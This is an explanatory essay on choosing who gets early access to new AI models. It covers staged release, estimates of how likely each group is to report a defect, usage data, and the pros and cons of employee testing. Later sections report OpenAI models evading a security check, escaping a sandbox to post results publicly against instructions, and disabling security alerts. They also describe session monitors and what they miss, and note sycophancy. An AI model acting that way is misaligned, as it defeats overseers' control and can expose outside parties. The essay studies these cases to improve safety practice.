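# Choosing who gets a new AI model first

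## What early access is and who can be given it

Early access to an AI model is permission to use it before its general release, when it becomes available to anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee. The people and organisations with early access are the early-access population. They may be a few hundred of the developer's staff, a government institute that tests for dangerous capabilities, a bank trying the model on its paperwork, or 1% of a chatbot's users, who may not know that the model has changed.

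Developers grant early access for several reasons, including publicity and sales. The safety reason is to find defects, meaning behaviours of the model or its safeguards that the developer would want to fix before general release. Every model has defects, and some appear only when people use the model for their own purposes. It is better for these to appear among a few hundred early users than among hundreds of millions of people, but whether they do depends a good deal on who the early users are.

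*Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, treats who qualifies for access as one of the central questions in any limited release. It also asks how deep the access goes, meaning which components of the system an outsider can reach and what they may do with each. The paper warns that selecting people by priority areas of expertise may exclude contributions that nobody foresaw.

Early access is temporary, unlike schemes that would restrict a model permanently. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a permanent scheme with three tiers of access, the highest of which would be open only to vetted organisations. Regulators would administer the tiers. People given early access stand in for a larger public that will get the model later, so it makes sense to ask how well they represent that public.

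### Lead units in engineering

Engineers have long put a few items, called lead units, into service before the rest so that defects appear in them first. In aviation, an operator flies a few aircraft for more hours than the others, or on harder duty, and inspects them closely. If a crack appears in a lead aircraft at 6,000 hours, the crews of identical aircraft at 4,000 hours have time to act. The US Army ran a programme called Lead the Fleet to learn how much damage each of its helicopter models actually accumulates, because its maintenance schedules were typically based on a worst-case guess about how crews fly.

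Nuclear engineers do something similar with fuel, which sits in a reactor core in bundles of rods called assemblies. *Lead Test Assemblies*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a lead test assembly as one containing design features or materials that the NRC has not approved for unrestricted use in the core. According to Clifford's NRC slides, *Accident Tolerant Fuel Lead Test Assemblies*, these assemblies demonstrate how a new design performs in a working reactor, allow poolside inspection after irradiation, and supply irradiated material for study in hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians can take it apart. Three fuel makers have loaded such assemblies at eight nuclear plants since spring 2018, according to Power Magazine.

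The method works only if the lead unit has the same design as the rest of the fleet and is used earlier and at least as hard. A lead aircraft with a different wing develops different cracks, and a clean inspection of an aircraft that has flown only gentle routes is weak evidence that those on rough routes are sound.

Nuclear practice relaxes the second condition. Under the rule as an NRC letter sets it out, an operator may load a limited number of lead test assemblies that have not completed representative testing, provided that they go into "nonlimiting core regions". These positions have more margin to the safety limits than the most heavily loaded ones, so the new fuel meets milder conditions than some of its successors will. The regulator gives up some information in return for safety. Engineers recover part of it by using measurements of the irradiated fuel to qualify the computer codes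 that predict how it behaves elsewhere. An AI developer who begins with careful users on easy tasks makes the same trade-off, but has no comparably trusted way to predict a model's behavior in harsh use from its behavior in mild use.

### What differs for an AI model

A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and every server that runs the model loads the same numbers. Its copies are therefore identical and do not wear out, unlike helicopters of one type, which differ slightly when new and more as they age. Any defect in the model is in every copy from the first day, so no copy can develop it before the others.

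People use the same model in different ways, and a defect shows when someone supplies the input that triggers it, such as a question in a certain language, a conversation that runs for weeks, or a file in an odd format. Variety of use therefore matters more here than hours of service, the aviation engineer's measure. A thousand programmers can ask for coding help every day for a month without once producing the conversation that a lonely person has with the same model late at night. The choice of early users therefore determines which defects can be found. An early group's coverage is the share of later uses, and so of the defects tied to them, that its own use includes. Coverage takes the place of the engineers' second condition: the early use has to include the demanding uses that will come later.

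A model can be copied exactly, so the first condition, sameness of design, is met when early users and the later public receive the same version. Often they do not. A developer saves successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, during and after training, and testers may work with an earlier checkpoint than the one the public gets. By the time of release, a defect they reported may be gone and a new one may have appeared.

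The model is also only one part of what people use. The product includes safeguards that keep the model from producing harmful output, and some of these are separate from the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator that people could use through ChatGPT, lists several safeguards, including ChatGPT's refusals to write prompts on sensitive topics and classifiers that check incoming prompts. A developer can change these without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a system-level technique, introduced in July 2022, that made the people in images more varied when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender, so anyone who had tested the product in June had tested a different system.

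Developers sometimes limit what early users can do with a model as well as who gets access. OpenAI first offered its video generator Sora 2 by limited invitation and restricted all video uploads and any image upload that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards.) These restrictions protected people whose likeness a user might misuse, but they also meant that the first users could reveal little about what goes wrong with such uploads, however well OpenAI had chosen them.

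A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a new version and restore the earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Toh and Jain list other things a host can do after release, including monitoring use, limiting its rate, cutting off an abuser and updating the safeguards. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Early access is therefore a means of control only while the developer, and anyone it gives the weights to, keeps them from spreading. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

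### The candidates and how to compare them

Five groups are candidates for the role of lead unit.

In most releases, the developer's own employees get the model first and use it for real work, which is called internal deployment. They are easy to reach and bound by contract, but their work covers only a narrow part of what the public will do with the model.

Outside researchers and independent evaluators mostly study the model instead of relying on it. An independent evaluator is an outside body, private or governmental, that uses its own methods to test a model before release.

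Trusted testers are outsiders whom the developer invites. They are either power users, chosen for their skill or reach, or vetted partners, which are organisations the developer judges unlikely to misuse the model. Google has recruited power users for its Gemini app through a form. According to Android Authority, the form covers the applicant's profession, how often they use AI tools and their experience with rival assistants.

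Business customers get early access through enterprise pilots, in which a company tries an unreleased or preview model on its own work. The company uses the model with documents, deadlines and old software that testers would not think to invent. If the model fails, some of the harm may fall on the company's clients.

Developers can give ordinary users early access at random, usually through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares the results. The group that gets the new model resembles the product's current users, but not the new users the model will attract, and its members have rarely volunteered.

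Four measures help in choosing among these groups. Representativeness is how closely a group's use matches later use, and coverage depends on it. Tolerance for harm is how much damage the group can absorb when the model misbehaves. It depends on whether the members know the risk and have agreed to it, and whether the damage stops with them. An employee testing the model may lose an afternoon to a bad answer, whereas a clinic's pilot can harm patients who never agreed to the risk. Quality of feedback is how well a report helps the developer reproduce and fix a defect, so a full transcript with an explanation of what went wrong ranks well above a click on a thumbs-down icon. Commercial pressure covers interests that bias the choice of group or the group's reports, such as a tester's hope of another invitation, a customer's wish for a discount, or the developer's launch date.

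The measures conflict. Randomly chosen users are the most typical but have usually agreed to the least. The evaluators who write the best reports may never use the model as a customer would.

### The usual stages of release

Staged release is older than ChatGPT. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes it as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined period, with time between stages to watch for malicious use and study potential harms. The paper's early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it did research internally and with outside partners. GPT-2's stages were model sizes, whereas the stages that developers describe today are mostly groups of people.

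The best survey of those sequences is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure about their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven of the 13 earned the point for disclosing the stages of the model's release. The index lists the typical steps, based on what developers do: internal deployment, work with trusted third-party testers, A/B testing, availability in certain products and jurisdictions, then general availability.

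Google describes nearly the same order in a passage that Wan and colleagues reproduce. The company "may start with testing internally", then release the model to trusted testers outside the company, then open it to a small portion of its users. It may also release the model in stages by country and language, checking before each expansion that its safeguards work as intended. Google requires further testing and safeguards before a product reaches people under 18.

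Google's example of a small portion of users is "Gemini Ultra users first", a group defined by the product they use rather than a random sample. Minors come last, which is prudent but means that the earlier stages can reveal little about how the model behaves with them. The passage commits Google to fairly little, since it opens with "As appropriate" and gives no group sizes, no durations and no finding that would stop the release from going further.

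Developers disclosed even less about who the early users are. They regularly give special access to customers and trusted third parties, but only Amazon and IBM said whether they did so and gave at least rough numbers of recipients in academia, industry, non-profits and government. Five companies named the outside parties they contract with to evaluate risk; Google did not. Wan and colleagues compiled the reports for six of the companies themselves from public documents, so a practice missing from those reports was not published but may still exist. Even so, an outsider in 2025 could learn that most of these developers released in stages, but seldom who was in each stage.

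### The first users of DALL·E 2

An early exception came in spring 2022, when OpenAI opened a preview of DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The preview had up to 400 places, and Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reported how the company had divided them.

| Group | Places | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 200 | 50% |
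| "Company friends" | 165 | 41% |
| Researchers | "a few" (25, by subtraction) | 6% |
| Creatives | 10 | 2.5% |

The friends were board members, a few employees of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, and some friends and relatives of staff. They and OpenAI's own employees held 365 of the 400 places. At most 35 people were chosen for what they knew or made rather than for their connection to the company.

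OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) later described the preview as open to "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users". That number matches the breakdown exactly if the 200 employees are excluded. The description lists artists and researchers first, although they made up about 35 of those 200 and the friends made up the rest.

OpenAI capped access at 400 users, Analytics India Magazine reported, to keep the number of images low enough for people to review them and study potential misuse. Much of the feedback would then come from the reviewers, so even a user who never wrote a report could contribute to it. Friends of the company are a reasonable choice for that purpose because they are easy to reach and unlikely to try to embarrass it. But they are a poor choice for finding out what strangers will try, and the safeguards had to withstand strangers. OpenAI conceded that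 limited access was not inclusive and might favour certain groups, but judged it the right starting point overall.

The preview widened quickly. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that early users had made over 3 million images by 18 May and that the company was about to admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. That post gives April as the start of the preview, but the later timeline gives March. A paid beta then brought in over a million users. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

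## How to estimate which defects a group will reveal

A group of early users can miss a defect because its members never use the model in a way that triggers it, or because they trigger it but don't report it. A short calculation accounts for both possibilities. Most of its inputs are guesses, but whoever chooses the group has to make each guess separately, so a colleague can dispute it.

The calculation starts with the number of reports to expect:

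> expected reports = conversations × share in the affected kind of use × defect rate × chance that someone notices an occurrence and reports it

The defect rate is the fraction of conversations of the affected kind in which the model misbehaves. Multiplying the group's number of conversations by the share that are of the affected kind, and then by the defect rate, gives the expected number of times the defect will occur in the group. Multiplying that number by the chance that an occurrence is reported gives the expected number of reports.

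If a group should send 0.1 reports on average, most groups like it will send none. To get a probability, suppose that each of n conversations has the same small chance p of leading to a report, whatever happens in the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to exp(−np), and np is the expected number of reports. Therefore:

> chance of at least one report = 1 − exp(−expected reports)

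One expected report gives a 63% chance of hearing about the defect, and three give 95%.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. A new model has a defect. In 1 of every 2,000 conversations in which someone asks for personal advice, it urges the person to break off contact with their family. Three groups use the model before its release.

The developer's employees hold 420,000 conversations with the new model. Only 0.2% of these, or 840, involve personal advice. The defect appears in about 1 in 2,000 personal-advice conversations, so it should occur 0.42 times on average. Employees know that they are testing and report 30% of what goes wrong, so the expected number of reports is 0.126, and the developer has about a 12% chance of receiving at least one. The table shows the same calculation for a random sample of users and for a team of outside researchers.

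| | Employees | Random users | Researchers, if they study personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 420,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that is personal advice | 0.2% | 2% | 100% |
| Expected occurrences | 0.42 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of a report per occurrence | 30% | 1% | 80% |
| Expected reports | 0.126 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one report | 12% | 10% | 98% |

The researchers have a 98% chance of revealing the defect only if they think of studying personal advice. The example gives that a 10% chance, so their overall chance is 98% of 10%, or about 10%. Multiplying the expected number of reports by 10% instead gives 0.4 reports and a 33% chance, which is wrong because the four reports arrive together or not at all.

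If the groups report the defect independently of one another, the probability that none of the three reports it is 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 72%. The developer therefore has about a 28% chance of learning about the defect from 1.43 million conversations.

The three groups have nearly the same chance of revealing the defect, but for different reasons, so different remedies help. Employees hardly ever ask this model for personal advice, so even if they reported every occurrence, their chance would be only 34%. The random users almost certainly encounter the defect, and about ten of them get the bad advice, but they rarely tell the developer. Doubling the sample raises the chance of a report to just 18% and exposes ten more people. Reviewing transcripts of the sample's existing conversations works far better. If the review catches half of the occurrences, it finds five on average, and the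 chance of finding at least one exceeds 99%. The developer only has to ask the researchers to study personal advice.

The 50% figure for the review is the most optimistic estimate in the example. A reviewer, human or automatic, looks for particular problems, so if nobody has thought of this defect, the reviewer may miss it just as the researchers did.

The same arithmetic shows that a lack of reports is only weak evidence that the defect is absent. If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had this defect, it should still put the probability at 42% after hearing nothing from all three groups. If it reviewed the random users' transcripts and found nothing, it should put the probability below 1%. One report may not be enough to make anyone act. If the developer waits for a second, matching report from its employees, the chance that it gets one is 0.7%.

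After release, the defect would no longer be rare in absolute terms. If the model had 100 million conversations a day and 2% of them were still about personal advice, the defect would occur 1,000 times a day.

### Where independence fails

The 28% is correct only if the groups miss the defect for unrelated reasons. If they share blind spots, so that the employees would report anything either of the other groups reported, the combined chance is only the employees' own 12%. If no two groups would report the same defect, it is 31%. The 28% is near the top of that range, so it is better read as optimistic.

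Different groups can miss the same defect because the defect itself is hard to notice. Bad advice that sounds warm and wise, for example, will get past an employee, a random user and quite possibly a researcher. Groups also share blind spots when they are drawn from similar people or follow the same list of things to check. Groups that tested the same early checkpoint will all miss a defect that was introduced later.

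Conversations within a group may also not be independent. Heavy users have a large share of any group's conversations, and if the defect appears only with a certain writing style, one heavy user may produce all of the occurrences or none. This doesn't change the expected number of occurrences, but it lowers the chance of at least one report, so a developer should count people as well as conversations.

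Some dependence between groups is useful. An employee's vague complaint that the model was "odd about my sister" could lead researchers to study personal advice. If the complaint raised the chance that they would look there from 10% to 90%, their chance of revealing the defect would rise to 88%.

### What people use AI models for

The 2% for random users is close to a measured figure. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to sort one message from each into 24 categories. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, computer programming 4.2%, and tutoring or teaching 10.2%. Consumer users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

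The 1.9% is uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues compared the classifier with human annotators on 149 public messages and found moderate agreement on topics (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier chose self-expression, the heading that includes personal reflection, less often than the humans did. Conversation length can also distort such figures. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that conversations about health, relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than those about translation or image creation, so these topics make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues drew one message per conversation, which should limit this problem.

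How broadly one draws the category matters more. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, sorted conversations by what the user takes away from them and classed 11% as guidance. The expected number of reports from random users would rise more than fivefold if the invented defect affected that whole category, and would fall if it affected only advice about parents. The share used in the estimate has to match the conversations the defect affects, and before anyone has found the defect, one can only guess which those are.

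Usage shares also differ by product. Chatterji and colleagues compare their 4.2% share for programming with the 33% that an earlier Anthropic study found among work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Anthropic study leaving out queries unrelated to any occupation. A developer that uses another company's usage shares to estimate its own may be wrong by a large factor.

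Use also varies by occupation. Technical help made up 37% of work-related messages from users in computer-related jobs, who are probably the nearest match to an AI developer's staff, compared with 16% for engineers and scientists and about 8% for everyone else. These people were using personal accounts, so code may make up an even larger share of their use at the office. The 0.2% for employees in the example is a guess that assumes it does.

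The shares also change over time. Work-related messages fell from 47% of consumer ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 27% a year later, mostly because existing users changed their habits. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports OpenAI data in which the decline continued through December 2025. On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic's March report (2026), which gives these figures, points to students' winter holidays and an influx of casual users.

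Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people turn from business correspondence and slide decks to emotional support and medical questions. Staff who try a model only from Monday to Friday miss the days when personal use is most common. Some uses are almost absent for most of the year. US tax questions, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April 2026 as on an average day in May. Testers would learn little about them from a three-week trial in September.

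Early users can also be very different from later ones. In ChatGPT's first few months, about 80% of active users whose names indicated a gender had typically masculine names, but by July 2025, 52% had typically feminine names, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making and analysing images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

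All of these ChatGPT figures leave people out. Chatterji's team excluded anyone who gave an age under 18, and OpenAI does the same in its newer adoption figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers personal accounts but not business plans or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the data therefore probably understate business and technical use.

### How often users notice and report

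The reporting chance is the hardest input to estimate, and the evidence suggests it is low. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one in 10,000 of a year's conversations and found about 60,000 messages that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down before writing again. Users sent something like 500 billion messages that year, so roughly one message in a thousand received such a rating. Since 86% of the ratings were positive, there was about one thumbs-down per 7,000 messages. A harmful answer should draw more complaints than an average one, but the 1% in the example may still be too high.

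The researchers also tried to infer satisfaction from what users wrote next, with little success. Their classifier barely agreed with human judges, who barely agreed with each other. The ratings are therefore uncertain, but self-expression had the highest, with more than seven good interactions for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. Users have an immediate reason to complain when code doesn't run, but they may be pleased with bad advice about their marriage.

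Anthropic's study of personal guidance supports that worry. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they would account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Satisfaction and flattery were therefore both high when people talked about their personal lives. The two findings are only suggestive, because they concern different products and rest on imperfect classifiers.

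Skilled and sincere users can be wrong even about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

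The programmers took 19% longer on tasks on which they could use AI. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The programmers' own logs of the hours they spent on each task contradicted their impression. They could not have discovered the slowdown from any single task, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Finding it required random assignment and a comparison across many tasks.

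This was a small trial in an unusual setting, and Becker and colleagues say it does not show that AI tools are useless elsewhere. Misjudging one's speed also differs from overlooking a wrong answer, which an expert often catches at once. The trial is most useful as evidence about diffuse defects, which make many results slightly worse without making any one of them look broken. Early users might sincerely recommend a new model that had such a defect.

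METR's attempt to repeat the measurement, which began in August 2025, had a different problem. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The 57 developers it recruited, ten of them from the first study, submitted more than 800 tasks. The raw results now pointed to time savings of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, although both ranges of uncertainty included a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. It believes AI tools probably speed developers up more than they did in early 2025, but cannot say by how much.

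Volunteers for an early-access programme also decide whether to take part and which tasks to bring, but the bias is probably in the opposite direction. People who like AI sign up, and they bring work they expect the model to do well.

Testers may judge a new model more accurately if they know about the problem. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. Lower answers are not necessarily more accurate, but a developer could tell its testers about the trial before asking whether the new model is better.

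### Seven kinds of defect

Defects can be sorted by which input is small, since that determines what reveals them.

| Kind of defect | Example | Small input | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible | The model breaks the layout of tables | None | Almost any group |
| Rare | One answer in 100,000 gives a fatal dose | Defect rate | Very large samples, or tests aimed at the topic |
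| Pleasing to the user | The model praises a bad business plan | Reporting chance | Transcript review, measured outcomes |
| Slow to appear | A user comes to depend on the model over months | Share of use | Following the same people for a long time |
| Needing a hostile user | A trick gets past the safeguards | Share of use | People who attack the model on purpose |
| Arising in long agent tasks | The model deletes a file in its third hour of work | Share of use, reporting chance | Real projects with complete logs |
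| Confined to a language or age group | Safeguards fail in Burmese | Share of use | Recruiting from that group |

Even a frequent and visible defect can last for months if each occurrence is harmless. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the habit "crept in subtly" and did not show up as a failed evaluation. Gizmodo reports that the company noticed the word "goblin" becoming more common after GPT-5.1 but apparently wasn't very concerned, and that it investigated again after users of GPT-5.4 complained. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent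 per response as in other responses. An early group in which nobody had chosen the Nerdy setting would have seen the habit much less often.

Defects that please users are more dangerous because users have no reason to complain about them. One example is the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI, in Fortune's words, "seemingly managed to miss" in testing. Adding more users of the same kind will not help much. The developer needs a judge other than the user, or a result it can measure without asking anyone's opinion.

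A larger group also can't reveal defects that appear only after long use, so 10,000 people using a model for a week can't replace 200 people using it for a year. People also try more kinds of task over time. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many distinct tasks on ChatGPT as in their first four weeks. A month's trial with newcomers would therefore miss about half of the kinds of task they try within six months.

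The calculation hardly works for defects that only a hostile user would trigger. A defect rate describes how often people meet a fault by chance, but an attacker looks for faults and tries again after each failure. A million sincere conversations may include no attempt at a trick that works once in 1,000 tries, while an attacker who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and can then publish it.

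People see less of what a model does in long agent tasks, where it works through many steps with little supervision. Anthropic found that among sessions that produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in Claude's chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in its coding agent, Claude Code, contained a single human prompt. A user who writes once and collects the result has fewer chances to notice that something went wrong along the way, so reports from such users need to be supplemented with logs. A count of conversations also means little when one session may include hundreds of actions.

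Even a good random sample can miss a defect that affects only a small group of users. Suppose that the family-advice defect from the example occurs only in a language that 0.5% of users write in. The random sample of a million conversations then contains about 100 requests for personal advice in that language, and there is only a 5% chance that the defect occurs in any of them, so even a review of every transcript would probably miss it. A language with a small share of users can still have many of them. OpenAI names Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese as the languages whose share of ChatGPT's users has grown fastest since July 2023, and each has at least a million active users. OpenAI's published shares can't be used to make this calculation for children, because they exclude everyone under 18.

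## Employees as the first users

A developer's own employees are well placed to find defects that arise in long agent tasks. They have large projects to give the model and can leave it working for hours or days. The developer owns the machines the model works on, so it can keep a complete log of every session. Employees also tend to have a model well before anyone else. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in March 2023, as Pistillo notes in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026).

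Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still in training. In a system card passage quoted by Pistillo, the company describes giving out several snapshots, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Staff also made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before its release. Employees who work with successive snapshots can notice when a defect appears and whether a fix has worked. The developer needs to record which snapshot each report is about, because the public may get a later one.

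An employee who finds a defect can send the log to the people who trained the model and repeat the task with them the same afternoon. If the defect is serious, the developer can cut off access at once, without breaking a contract or letting down a paying customer. The logs are also useful later. OpenAI used more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks to forecast how GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, would behave.

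Staff use also shows how a model behaves in real work, which can differ from how it behaves in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares the two in models that often reason about how someone will grade them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI somewhat. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped to rank models, but they did not predict well how often each would misbehave.

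Real work also produces situations that few people would think to test. A user at OpenAI told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed this general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when staff used the model.

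OpenAI began with limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes got round the restriction. In one case it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. It disclosed this in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI's evaluations before internal deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour.

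The company paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training a model to remember them made it stay within its limits for longer.

OpenAI then introduced a monitor that follows the model's whole session. Many safeguards for AI assistants judge one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

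To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That rating was partly due to luck, because one of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks to 20 July.

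This is good evidence that staff use can reveal defects that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many employees, sessions or failures there were, or how much "considerably more" is. A replay covers only the failures the company already knows about, and the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't say whether employees or the monitoring first alerted it to the failures. If it was the monitoring, a developer that gave its staff a similar model without monitoring might have learned much less.

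One of the failures had effects outside the company, though it happened in an internal evaluation rather than in everyday staff work. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted the result publicly.

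OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the method and built on it while the company Prime Intellect was testing the model on the same contest.

The contestants gained from this, and OpenAI may have lost little besides control of a training method. But a customer's data or working attack code could have spread the same way. Withdrawing the model from staff would not have let OpenAI take back what the model had already published.

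### What staff will miss

OpenAI accepts that internal use reflects how its researchers work, so findings may not carry over to other settings. It adds that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next.

Rare failures can also take a long time to appear in internal use. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 3,000 employees each run ten sessions every working day, and that a defect appears in one session in a million. Even if someone notices every occurrence, the developer needs about 100 working days for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If it limits access to 100 employees, it needs about 3,000 working days, or 12 years. Limiting internal access is a good way to contain common failures of a new kind, such as those of the long-running model, but the developer can't conclude much about rare failures from a month in which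 none appear.

Many OpenAI employees turn first to GPT-6.2 Sol, a model released in November 2026, for both technical and non-technical work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A developer employs lawyers, recruiters and accountants as well as programmers, and should include them early. Even so, office work by adults at a technology company can't show how the model responds to a teenager who is avoiding homework.

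Encouraging employees to use the model in their private lives would help less than a developer might expect. Complete logs of their conversations make their reports useful, but also give them a reason not to discuss their health or marriage with the model. The developer could exempt private conversations from review, but it would then depend on employees to notice and report problems.

Employees also know how the model tends to behave. They have learned how to phrase requests, which tasks to avoid and when to start again, and after a few months they may not notice that they are working around defects. New recruits can help identify these defects if someone asks them early on what surprised them.

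The financial interests of AI company employees are harder to assess. They often hold shares or options, and a lot of money can depend on a launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing until the next year, while Anthropic was days away from its own listing. An employee whose report delays a release may cost colleagues money and make their work harder.

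The same shares would lose value after a scandal, which gives employees a reason to report serious defects. Which motive is stronger probably depends on timing, since a complaint is more welcome three months before the launch than three days before it. Developers do sometimes accept a delay, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The warnings about Bard

Frequent, accurate staff reports can also have no effect. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The following month, Bloomberg reported that Google had asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch, and that some had criticized it harshly. One called it a pathological liar. Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death. In February,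 an employee had asked Google not to launch Bard in an internal message group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

Bloomberg also reported that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who found that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate. Google did launch Bard with a waiting list in two countries and called it an experiment.

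Google employees who tried Bard noticed that it gave dangerous advice about flying and diving, and they reported it, which is what an early group is for. At a company of Google's size, somebody will object to almost any product, and journalists naturally quote the harshest comments, but this was a specific defect that others could have checked. A developer can make such reports harder to set aside by deciding, before anyone tries the model, which findings will stop the release and who has the power to stop it.

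### Why internal use can be the riskiest stage

Employees are a safe first group for a chatbot that only writes text. An agent that acts on computers is different because its mistakes can affect people who have never used it.

Agents inside an AI company may also have more power than customers would give them. OpenAI says models used in its research have substantial access to tools, computing power and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* distinguishes misuse by attackers from unauthorised actions that a model takes by itself, and notes that the second danger, which requires no malicious user, applies to internal development as well as to release.

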